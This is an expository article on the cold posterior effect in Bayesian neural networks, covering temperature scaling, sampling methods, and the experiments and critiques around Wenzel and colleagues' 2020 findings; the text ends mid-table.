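# The cold posterior effect in Bayesian neural networks

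## Bayesian prediction with neural networks and the role of temperature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, often millions. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the parameters that fits a set of labelled examples, then uses that setting for every prediction. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings, weighting each by a probability that depends on how plausible the setting was beforehand and how well it fits the examples. When settings that fit the examples equally well disagree about a new input, the average prediction is less confident, which is the main practical reason for using a Bayesian neural network.

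A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over many settings of its weights, each counted according to its probability under Bayes' rule. The cold posterior effect is the finding that these averages often predict new data better when the probabilities are sharpened, so that the favoured settings count for more than Bayes' rule prescribes. A number called the temperature, a term from physics, controls the sharpening. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), by Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, named the effect and measured it in an image classifier and a text classifier. The finding is awkward for theory because, under certain conditions, the unsharpened average is the best possible forecast.

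### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

Consider a classifier. For an input $x$, such as a photograph, a network with parameters $\theta$ outputs a probability $p(y\mid x,\theta)$ for every possible label $y$. The training set $D$ consists of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with their labels $y_i$. Bayesian inference, as Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set it out, starts from a prior and a likelihood. The prior $p(\theta)$ is a probability distribution over parameter settings, chosen before anyone looks at the data; the usual default for neural networks is a Gaussian centred on zero. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the setting $\theta$ gives to all the training labels together, the product of $p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)$ over the training set. Bayes' rule multiplies the two to give the posterior:

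$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

The sign $\propto$ stands for a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a new input $x^*$ the posterior predictive is the prediction averaged over parameters drawn from the posterior:

$$p(y\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta.$$

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier has only three possible parameter settings, A, B and C.

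| Setting | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of "cat" for a new photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.294 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.353 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.353 | 0.2 |

The posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.294 × 0.9 + 0.353 × 0.6 + 0.353 × 0.2, or about 0.547. The closest non-Bayesian alternative is to predict with the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single parameter setting with the highest posterior density. Here B and C tie, so the MAP prediction is 0.6 or 0.2, depending on which we choose. In real networks with a Gaussian prior, searching for the MAP estimate amounts to ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

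Researchers often measure predictive quality by test log-loss and calibration. Test log-loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the correct test labels, so lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label adds a loss of 0.11, while a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and it is usually measured by expected calibration error. To compute this, researchers sort test predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. A bin with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 0.10.

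A low calibration error is weak evidence by itself that a classifier is useful. On a test with ten equally common classes, a classifier that assigns 10% probability to every label is perfectly calibrated but has no practical value, and its log-loss is a poor 2.30. Studies therefore tend to report several measures. For example, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) uses accuracy, log-loss, calibration error and a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome.

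### Two ways of adding a temperature

The training loss $L(\theta)$ is the negative log-likelihood summed over the training set, shifted so that a perfect fit scores zero. A classifier needs no shift, since a perfect fit gives every training label probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Adding the negative log prior gives the posterior energy,

$$U(\theta)=L(\theta)-\log p(\theta),$$

and the posterior is then proportional to $\exp(-U(\theta))$. Physicists describe the probability of a state with energy $U$ in the same form, except that they divide the energy by a temperature. Doing the same here gives

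$$p_T(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;\exp(-U(\theta)/T)\;=\;\big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1$ this is ordinary Bayes. With $T$ below 1 it is a cold posterior: likelihood and prior both carry the exponent $1/T$, and the distribution becomes more peaked. Likelihood tempering puts the exponent on the likelihood alone and leaves the prior as it was:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid\theta)^{1/T}\,p(\theta).$$

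Usage varies. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the two, whereas Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, uses "cold posterior effect" for both. In the toy case, the two give visibly different answers at $T=1/2$, where the exponent is 2.

| | Ordinary Bayes, T = 1 | Cold posterior, T = 1/2 | Likelihood tempering, T = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior of A | 0.294 | 0.258 | 0.143 |
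| Posterior of B | 0.353 | 0.371 | 0.343 |
| Posterior of C | 0.353 | 0.371 | 0.514 |
| Predicted probability of "cat" | 0.547 | 0.529 | 0.437 |

B and C tie at $T=1$ because C's better fit exactly offsets its lower prior. The cold posterior preserves the tie because it squares two equal products of likelihood and prior. Likelihood tempering favours C, which fits better, and this changes the prediction from cat to dog. The difference persists in the limit of low temperature, where a cold posterior concentrates at the MAP estimate and likelihood tempering on the parameters that best fit the training data.

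For Gaussian priors the two versions are nonetheless interchangeable, provided one adjusts the prior, as Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, points out. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $v$ contributes $-\theta^2/(2v)$ to the log posterior for each parameter. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2v}\right)=-\frac{\theta^2}{2(Tv)},$$

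which is the log density of a Gaussian with variance $Tv$, up to a constant. A cold posterior at temperature $T$ with prior variance $v$ therefore equals likelihood tempering at the same $T$ with prior variance $Tv$. With $v=1$ and $T=0.1$, for example, the equivalent tempered model has a prior variance of 0.1. An experimenter who lowers the temperature of a cold posterior step by step is thus tightening the prior at every step as well.

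The translation does not work for every prior. The Cauchy prior, one of those Cheng and colleagues test, has a density proportional to $1/(1+\theta^2)$. At $T=1/2$ this becomes $1/(1+\theta^2)^2$, up to normalization. Its tails fall as $\theta^{-4}$ instead of $\theta^{-2}$, so rescaling $\theta$ cannot turn one density into the other.

The exponent on the likelihood has a plain reading. Because the likelihood is a product over observations, raising it to the power $1/T$ raises each observation's factor to that power:

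$$p(D\mid\theta)^{1/T}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)^{1/T}.$$

At $T=1/5$, each observation counts five times, as if the data set contained five copies of it. At $T=1/10$, the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, carry the weight of 500,000. Wenzel and colleagues call this overcounting the data, since exact copies add no information.

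Zhang notes that the powered likelihood is generally no longer a probability distribution over labels. For example, squaring probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.68 rather than 1. The tempered posterior over parameters is still a proper distribution in classification, because the likelihood never exceeds 1, which makes the normalising constant finite.

### Why T = 1 should predict best

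The case for $T=1$ rests on an idealised setting. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) formalises this setting. The true parameters are drawn at random from the prior, and the model with those parameters then generates the training data and one new input with its label. Suppose this process were repeated many times and we kept only the repetitions that produced the observed training set $D$ and new input $x^*$. In those repetitions, the true parameters would follow the posterior, so the new label would be $y$ with frequency $p(y\mid x^*,D)$, the posterior predictive.

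Now let a forecaster announce some other probabilities $q(y)$. Writing $p(y)$ for the posterior predictive, the expected log-loss is

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)\;=\;-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)\;+\;\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$, a measure of how much two distributions differ. By Gibbs' inequality it is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=p$. Any temperature that changes the forecast therefore raises the expected loss. In the toy case the expected log-loss is 0.6887 at $T=1$, 0.6894 for the cold posterior and 0.7130 for likelihood tempering. A similar argument covers accuracy and other measures. *Admissibility of a posterior predictive decision rule* (2015) proves that, for any loss function, the best rule is to minimise the loss averaged over the posterior predictive. The guarantee holds on average over repetitions,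 so another temperature can still score better on a single test set by chance.

Xu and Raginsky also split the minimum expected loss into two parts, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels and would remain even if the true parameters were known. *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Adlam, Snoek and Smith, 2020) gives the example of two people who label the same image differently. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which parameters are right, and more data reduces it. In the toy case, about 0.51 of the 0.69 is aleatoric, which is the average loss over the three settings if the true one were known. The other 0.18 or so is epistemic, the extra loss from not knowing which setting is true.

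Small simulations support the theory. Aitchison generated data from a known Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is much easier to handle than a neural network. With 50 input points and results averaged over 20 runs, test performance peaked at $T=1$ in both regression and classification. Adlam and colleagues ran a similar regression experiment with 100 points. The log-loss was lowest at $T=1$ when they gave the model the true noise level, but the best temperature moved away from 1 when they gave it a wrong one.

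The argument assumes that the prior and likelihood are correct and that the computation is exact. If a temperature below 1 predicts better by more than chance, at least one of these assumptions is false, and Wenzel and colleagues organise their search for a cause accordingly. A mismatch between the assumed prior or likelihood and the process that produced the data is called misspecification. When no parameter setting reproduces that process, the posterior typically concentrates on the single best-fitting setting as data accumulate, although an average over several settings might predict better (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025, *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*).

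Misspecification alone does not explain why the best temperature is below 1. Much of the earlier statistical work on misspecified models used temperatures above 1, to slow the posterior's concentration. Researchers also disagree about how worrying a best temperature below 1 should be. Wenzel and colleagues take it as a sign of a deeper and perhaps fixable fault. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that people who believe their model is misspecified should reflect that belief in the posterior, and that a benefit from $T<1$ is "neither surprising nor discouraging".

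### Computing the posterior

The posterior predictive of a neural network cannot feasibly be computed exactly, because it requires integrating over all the network's parameters. Sampling methods replace this integral with an average over a finite number of parameter settings drawn, at least approximately, from the posterior.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the reference standard for accuracy. It treats the parameters as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is $U(\theta)$. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in many small steps using gradients computed on the full training set, and proposes the end point as the next sample. The steps only approximate the true motion, so an accept-reject correction discards some proposals. With this correction, the samples converge to the exact posterior as the run grows longer. HMC requires a great deal of computation.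 In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. Larger steps save computation but make proposals less likely to be accepted. On CIFAR-10, raising the step size fifty-fold cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%.

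Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a substitute that needs less computation. It estimates each gradient from a minibatch, a small random subset of the training data, adds random noise to the step and omits the accept-reject correction. In the version that Wenzel and colleagues use, the variance of the added noise is proportional to $T$, so cooling the posterior means adding less noise. At $T=0$ the basic form of the algorithm becomes stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. Errors come from the noise in the minibatch gradients and from the finite step size, whose effect is not corrected without the accept-reject step.

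Variational inference replaces sampling by optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions $q(\theta)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Mean-field variational inference takes a family, usually Gaussian, in which the parameters are independent. That makes the method fast, but it cannot represent correlations between parameters, and Arbel and colleagues regard the assumption as too restrictive for a reliable approximation. The objective to minimise is

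$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big),$$

where the first term rewards fit to the data and the KL term keeps $q$ near the prior. Bayes' rule corresponds to $\lambda=1$, but practitioners often choose a smaller weight because it predicts better.

Wenzel and colleagues show that this choice is a temperature in disguise. Set $\lambda=T$ and divide the objective by $T$, which does not change which $q$ minimises it:

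$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{T}\log p(D\mid\theta)\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

This is the ordinary objective with the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$. Up to a constant, it equals the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior under likelihood tempering. The identity holds for any variational family, so a KL weight of 0.1 is likelihood tempering at $T=0.1$, even in papers that don't mention temperature.

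## How the effect was found and measured

### Tempering before 2020

Several groups had sharpened neural-network posteriors before 2020, some by mistake, and Wenzel and colleagues collected the cases. Among papers that used stochastic-gradient MCMC, Li and colleagues (2016) ran their sampler at $T=1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, because of an implementation error. *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) also inadvertently used $T=1/\sqrt{50000}$, about 0.0045, and a revision added a study of tempering. Leimkuhler and colleagues (2019) used temperatures below 0.001. Heek and Kalchbrenner (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Large Scale Image Classification*, counted each training example five times, which amounts to $T=1/5$. Their rough justification was data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of each image.

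Heek and Kalchbrenner's sampler had better accuracy and log-loss than a strong conventionally trained baseline on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. But the distribution they sampled was sharper than the Bayes posterior, so the results did not show that the Bayes posterior itself would beat the baseline.

Papers on variational inference also used tempering. They gave the KL term a weight below 1, which is likelihood tempering with $T$ equal to the weight. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2018) used weights of 1/2 and 1/10. Osawa and colleagues (2019) used 1/5 and 1/10, again to allow for data augmentation, and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used weights between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. Bae and colleagues (2018) tuned the weight but did not specify its value. Better predictions with a small KL weight don't necessarily mean that the exact posterior predicts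 badly, because the variational approximation has errors of its own. For example, mean-field variational inference can overestimate the variance of predictions, according to *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026). Still, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian neural network performed well at $T=1$.

Baldock and Marzari (2019), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*, deliberately varied the temperature. They used likelihood tempering with a wide uniform prior, and a small network with three hidden layers of 40 units to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. They ran HMC in parallel at 112 temperatures between 0.01 and 100 and regularly proposed swapping parameter settings between neighbouring temperatures. Hot chains move quickly, so the swaps bring cold chains to regions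 they would take very long to reach alone. An acceptance rule for the swaps keeps the distribution at each temperature correct.

With 50 or 500 training images, the test loss was lowest near $T=1$, and with 5,000 images it was lowest above 1. It was lowest far below $T=1$ only in a variant of the network whose final outputs had to lie between 0 and 1 before their conversion into probabilities. This variant cannot give any digit a probability above $e/(e+9)$, about 23%, so its loss per image cannot fall below 1.46. Baldock and Marzari attributed its low optimal temperature to its limited ability to express confident probabilities.

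Wenzel and colleagues cite Baldock and Marzari's plot for the ordinary network as similar to their own, although its minima lie at or above $T=1$. The plot also shows the average loss of individual samples, not the loss of their averaged prediction. Averaging tends to help most when samples disagree, as they do at high temperatures, so the best temperature for the posterior predictive may have been even higher. Baldock and Marzari had shown that $T=1$ is not always best, but not that the best temperature is generally below 1.

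### The 2020 experiment

Wenzel and colleagues tested one image classifier and one text classifier. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network with shortcut connections between layers, classified CIFAR-10 images, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The CNN-LSTM, which combines convolutional and recurrent layers, labelled IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 20,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. Every parameter in both networks had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The temperature scaled both the likelihood and the prior, so these were cold posteriors in the strict sense.

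The CIFAR-10 runs augmented the training images by flipping them left to right at random, padding each with a blank border four pixels wide and cropping it back to its original size at a random position.

Like HMC, the sampler moves a particle over the surface $U(\theta)$, but with friction and a random kick at every step, a motion that physicists call Langevin dynamics. It stores a momentum $m$ alongside the parameters $\theta$. Each step has four parts:

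1. Draw a minibatch, 128 images in the CIFAR-10 runs, and use it to estimate the gradient of $U$ over the whole training set.
2. Shrink the momentum by friction, then push it downhill along the estimated gradient.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a variance proportional to $T$.
4. Move the parameters along the momentum.

In symbols,

$$m\leftarrow(1-h\gamma)\,m-h\,\widehat{\nabla U}(\theta)+\sqrt{2\gamma hT}\,M^{1/2}R,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+h\,M^{-1}m,$$

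where $h$ is the step size, $\gamma$ the friction, $\widehat{\nabla U}$ the minibatch estimate of the gradient and $R$ a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. The matrix $M$, called a preconditioner, adjusts for the fact that gradients in some layers are larger and noisier than in others. The sampler estimates it afresh at intervals, for example once per epoch (one pass through the training data), and holds it fixed in between.

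The CIFAR-10 settings give $h\gamma=0.02$ at the largest step size. Each step then keeps 98% of the momentum and, ignoring $M$, adds noise with standard deviation $0.2\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.2 at $T=1$ and 0.002 at $T=10^{-4}$. The formula for the gradient term does not depend on $T$.

Large steps are fast but introduce error, so Wenzel and colleagues ran the sampler in cycles, lowering the step size in each one from its starting value to zero along a cosine curve. They saved one parameter setting at the end of each cycle, where the simulation is most accurate, and then started again with large steps. A CIFAR-10 run lasted 1,500 epochs in cycles of 50, with sampling from epoch 150, which gives 27 saved networks per temperature. The CNN-LSTM ran for 500 epochs in cycles of 25, with sampling from epoch 50. Those settings imply 18 saved networks, but Wenzel and colleagues report seven.

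The baseline was a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For ResNet-20, Wenzel and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs with a standard recipe and the same data augmentation, and it reached 92.22% test accuracy. The Gaussian prior implies a penalty of $\theta^2/100{,}000$ per parameter when the objective is averaged over 50,000 images. The baseline's penalty on large weights was at least a hundred times stronger, so this baseline is not the MAP estimate of the sampled posterior. The baseline for the text model used the same prior as the sampler, but it overfitted after about ten epochs. They therefore reported its best test score from any epoch, which makes the baseline look better.

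### Accuracy and log-loss across temperatures

At $T=1$, the averaged ResNet-20 prediction had an accuracy of 88.2% and a log-loss of 0.358, clearly worse than the single SGD network. Both measures improved significantly once the temperature dropped below about 1/10, and the improvement lasted down to $T=10^{-4}$, the lowest temperature tested. At that temperature, the averaged prediction also beat the SGD network's accuracy of 92.22%, making at least a third fewer errors than at $T=1$.

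At $T=1$, the text classifier had an accuracy of about 82% and a log-loss of 0.425. It performed best at temperatures between roughly 0.01 and 0.2 and, unlike the other network, got worse when cooled further. For both networks, cold posteriors also improved the Brier score and the expected calibration error, which measure the quality of the predicted probabilities.

The comparison between temperatures is better controlled than the comparison with SGD, because the model, the prior and the number of networks stay the same. The SGD comparison is between an average of 27 networks and a single network, and averaging several networks usually helps, whatever method produced them. Wenzel and colleagues note that other ways of building ensembles may be more practical.

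### Checks on the sampler

An inaccurate sampler could produce the same pattern even if the true posterior predicted well, so Wenzel and colleagues spent much of the paper testing theirs. They began with two statistics from physics. The kinetic temperature is the average squared momentum per parameter, after rescaling by $M$. Friction removes momentum at every step and noise puts some back, and the two balance when the variance of the momentum is close to $T$. With the numbers above, and ignoring the gradient, the variance $v$ satisfies

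$$v=0.98^2\,v+0.04\,T,$$

so $v\approx1.01\,T$. The 1% excess comes from the finite step size and vanishes as the steps shrink. Minibatch noise adds further variance, so a careless simulation tends to run too hot. For a correct simulation the distribution of the kinetic temperature is known exactly, and 99% of readings should fall inside its 99% interval.

The configurational temperature is the average of each parameter multiplied by the derivative of $U$ with respect to that parameter, and it should also equal $T$. For example, if a single parameter has $U=\theta^2/(2s)$, its distribution at temperature $T$ is Gaussian with variance $Ts$, so the average of $\theta\,U'(\theta)=\theta^2/s$ is $T$.

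Wenzel and colleagues computed both statistics at $T=1$, with and without the preconditioner and the cyclical step size.

| Network | Preconditioner | Cyclical steps | Kinetic readings in 99% interval | Configurational temperature | Accuracy | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% | 0.358 |
| ResNet-20 | no | yes | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% | 0.350 |
| ResNet-20 | yes | no | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% | 0.381 |
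| ResNet-20 | no | no | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% | 0.507 |
| CNN-LSTM | yes | yes | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% | 0.425 |
| CNN-LSTM | no | yes | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% | 0.693 |
| CNN-LSTM | yes | no | 49% | 0.99 | 74.5% | 0.579 |
| CNN-LSTM | no | no | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% | 0.698 |

With both refinements, the ResNet-20 sampler came very close to the ideal kinetic result, and the CNN-LSTM sampler fell a little short of it. None of the four ResNet-20 versions brought accuracy at $T=1$ close to 92%, which suggests that modest simulation errors do not explain the low accuracy. The configurational temperature is a weak test for the CNN-LSTM because it stayed close to 1 even for versions of the sampler whose predictions were no better than random guessing.

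Wenzel and colleagues next tested whether the missing accept-reject correction could explain the effect by comparing their sampler with HMC on artificial data. They drew a two-layer network with ten units per layer from its prior and used it to label random five-dimensional inputs with one of three classes. They then sampled the posteriors of networks with one, two and three layers, given 100 training points. Both samplers used full-data gradients to isolate the effect of the correction. Both predicted best at $T=1$ for all three depths. Theory guarantees this result, on average, only for the two-layer network, because it matches the one that generated the data.

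The two samplers' predictions agreed closely, with a KL divergence of about $10^{-5}$ for one layer and $10^{-3}$ for two and three. HMC converged well for temperatures from 0.05 to 1, judging by a comparison of five independent chains. At lower temperatures it converged well only for the one-layer network, and its 2,500 samples were equivalent to as few as 189 independent ones at depth three. The task was also very hard to learn. Wenzel and colleagues plot log-losses between about 1.07 and 1.11, while assigning equal probability to the three classes gives 1.10.

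Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether minibatch noise could explain the effect. They repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with batches of 32, 64, 128 and 256 images, and a temperature below 1 was best for every size. The CNN-LSTM gave the same result. If noisy gradients were spoiling the samples, larger batches should have helped, but the smallest batch gave the best log-loss for both models (32 for ResNet-20 and 16 for the CNN-LSTM). Wenzel and colleagues describe the gradient noise as an extra source of heat and suggest that its uneven spread across directions might improve generalisation, but they did not pursue the idea.

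A finite number of samples could also put $T=1$ at a disadvantage. Networks drawn at $T=1$ differ more from one another than networks drawn at low temperatures, so an average over 27 of them is a noisier estimate of the true posterior predictive. To estimate the log-loss of an infinitely large ensemble, Wenzel and colleagues fitted the curve

$$C(S)=C(\infty)+\frac{a_1}{S}+\frac{a_2}{S^2}$$

to the log-loss $C(S)$ of ensembles of $S$ networks. For ResNet-20 at $T=1$ the limit was 0.341, only slightly better than the 0.358 measured, and still worse than the cold posteriors. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) supports the view that ensemble size is a minor factor for accuracy. In its ResNet-20 experiments, eight samples were enough to bring accuracy within 1% of its final value, both for a cold posterior and for a posterior with a modified prior.

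Wenzel and colleagues also tested whether the sampler destroys something useful that SGD gets from its starting point. They trained a ResNet-20 with SGD until it converged, switched to the sampler for 500 epochs and then switched back to SGD. The network recovered its original accuracy and log-loss, so SGD could still find a good solution from where the sampler had left it.

### From small networks to a ResNet

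The size of the effect depends on the size of the network. Wenzel and colleagues sampled plain multilayer networks on CIFAR-10, first varying the number of layers with the width fixed at 128 units, then varying the width with the depth fixed at three layers. The best temperature fell as the networks became deeper or wider. This finding also weakens the HMC comparison, which used a network with ten units per layer, where one would expect the least trouble. In technical notes on the paper, Matt Graham found it unclear whether the samplers would also agree on realistic models and data.

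Yao (2020), in *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, raised a broader doubt about the first version of the paper, arguing that a more powerful test would run several chains and check that they mix. Chains mix when they end up sampling the same distribution from different starting points. Yao also pointed to a visible gap between HMC and the Langevin sampler at two and three layers, and doubted that even HMC would mix on a ResNet, whose posterior has many separate peaks. The gap on the small networks looks minor, given a KL divergence of about 0.001. The objection about mixing is harder to answer. The kinetic temperature describes the momentum, which friction makes nearly independent of its past values within roughly 50 of the largest steps, so the momentum can have the right distribution long before the parameters have explored the posterior. The extrapolation to an infinite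 ensemble is similarly limited, because it predicts the effect of more samples from the same chain and cannot account for regions that the chain never visits.

Later work adds reasons for caution about samplers of this type. *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025) cites an argument by Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin (2021) that these samplers have an acceptance probability of effectively zero. An accept-reject step has to compare each move with its reverse, which the discretised dynamics cannot produce. A related sampler, whose acceptance probability can be computed, had an acceptance rate of only about 25% at a step size that works well in practice.

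*Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), which uses the kinetic temperature as a diagnostic, explains that discretisation and minibatch errors have a larger effect at low temperatures, where the random part of the momentum is small. A run set to $T=10^{-4}$ may therefore be sampling at a higher temperature. This makes the exact best temperature uncertain, but it does not explain the poor predictions at $T=1$.

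The checks make it unlikely that the effect comes from too few samples, a particular batch size, or a gross failure to simulate the dynamics. They do not establish that 27 networks from one chain represent the full posterior of a ResNet-20. A more careful attempt to sample that posterior takes considerable computation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* reports about 30 million epochs in total for its ResNet-20 posteriors on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,500 for each of Wenzel and colleagues' runs. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues made a more direct check by running full-batch HMC on modern networks, and they found significant gains over standard training.

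### Changes to the likelihood

The sampler did not appear to cause the effect, which left the prior and the likelihood as possible causes. Wenzel and colleagues' experiments with the prior suggested, but did not prove, that it was responsible. They thought the likelihood was a less probable cause because the same function works well in ordinary training.

*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* claimed that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with the likelihood $p(y\mid x,\theta)^{1/T}$, which would have removed the puzzle. Wenzel and colleagues replied that this expression needs renormalising, and that the normalising constant depends on $\theta$. Suppose that in a two-class problem, one parameter setting gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.5. At $T=1/2$ the squared values are 0.64 and 0.25, a ratio of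 2.56. After renormalisation they become 0.94 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.88. The cold posterior therefore favours the confident setting more strongly than the renormalised model would.

Wenzel and colleagues found a formal way to make the claim true for classification. It adds an outcome that never occurs and assigns it the missing probability, which is 0.32 for the confident setting and 0.5 for the other. They rejected this as un-Bayesian because it gives positive probability to an event known to be impossible.

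Wenzel and colleagues took common training techniques more seriously as a possible cause. With data augmentation, the sampler no longer uses the likelihood of a fixed set of images. Batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using averages over the minibatch, makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. The ResNet-20 runs used both techniques, so the team repeated the experiment without augmentation and with a form of normalisation that does not depend on the batch. The best accuracy was then 87.8%, at $T=0.0193$, compared with 87.1% at $T=1$. The log-loss was 0.393 at the lower temperature and 0.392 at $T=1$, a difference well within the error bars.

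Removing these techniques reduced the accuracy gain from more than four percentage points to 0.7 and eliminated the gain in log-loss at that temperature. Wenzel and colleagues called the experiment "slightly inconclusive" and judged that such techniques probably do not account for the effect, mainly because the CNN-LSTM used neither technique and still predicted best at low temperatures.

Later researchers gave the ResNet-20 result more weight. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) lists several works in which naive data augmentation often caused the effect. Cheng and colleagues (2026) say that predictions are often, but not always, better at $T<1$. The CNN-LSTM result does not depend on augmentation, so it is stronger evidence of a problem elsewhere in the model than the ResNet-20 result. Of the two experiments, only the CNN-LSTM one needed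 both refinements for the sampler to work at all.

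## How a sharper likelihood moves probability onto perfect fits

Wenzel and colleagues' curves show that cooling improved predictions, but not what it did to the posterior. For likelihood tempering, a little calculus supplies most of the answer. With $L(\theta)$ as the training loss, the tempered posterior is

$$\pi_T(\theta)=\frac{p(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)/T}}{Z(T)},\qquad Z(T)=\int p(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)/T}\,d\theta.$$

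A parameter setting that fits the training data perfectly has $L=0$, so its factor $e^{-L/T}$ is 1 at every temperature. For a setting with a loss of 10, the factor is $e^{-10}$ at $T=1$ and $e^{-100}$ at $T=0.1$.

### Volume against fit

Perfect fits also get the largest likelihood factor at $T=1$, but the posterior may still put almost no probability on them because the prior gives them so little probability. Let $V(e)$ be the probability that a network drawn from the prior has a training loss of at most $e$. For networks with many weights, $V(e)$ is tiny when $e$ is small.

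Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an idea of the scale. They considered the chance that random initial weights would make the same predictions as a trained copy of Pythia 31M, a small language model, to within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats (units of log-loss with natural logarithms). Their estimate was about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. $V(e)$ could be much larger, because many other networks may fit the training text equally well, and the method tends to underestimate volumes.

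An invented network shows how volume and fit trade off. Suppose that $V(5)=\exp(-1000)$ and $V(e)$ grows in proportion to the 200th power of the loss $e$ until it reaches 1 at a loss of about 742. Because $V$ rises so steeply, most settings with loss at most $e$ have a loss close to $e$. Their combined weight, before division by $Z$, is therefore roughly $V(e)\exp(-e/T)$. The table gives the logarithm of this weight.

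| Loss $e$ | log V(e) | Log weight at T = 1 | Log weight at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1000 | −1005 | −1100 |
| 10 | −861 | −871 | −1061 |
| 200 | −262 | −462 | −4262 |
| 700 | −12 | −712 | −14012 |

At $T=1$, a setting with loss 10 has $e^{190}$ times the weight of a setting with loss 200, but the prior mass is $e^{599}$ times larger around 200 than around 10. The posterior mass is therefore $e^{409}$ times larger around 200, and the posterior sits near that loss. At $T=0.05$, the ratio of weights grows to $e^{3800}$, which outweighs the difference in prior mass, and the posterior moves to a loss of 10.

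### Two weights and one observation

The smallest useful example has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with independent Gaussian priors of mean 0 and variance 1. We observe their sum once, with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the observed value is 2. The training loss is

$$L(w)=\tfrac12(w_1+w_2-2)^2,$$

so the zero-loss set is the line $w_1+w_2=2$. The prior pulls the sum towards 0.

Tempering the likelihood here acts like changing the noise variance from 1 to $T$. The sum of the weights has prior mean 0 and prior variance 2, and its observed value is 2 with noise variance $T$, so its posterior is Gaussian with mean $4/(2+T)$ and variance $2T/(2+T)$. The observation carries no information about the difference between the weights, so the variance of $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$ stays at its prior value of 1.

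| T | Fitted sum | Variance of the sum | Variance along the unconstrained direction | Expected training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.556 |
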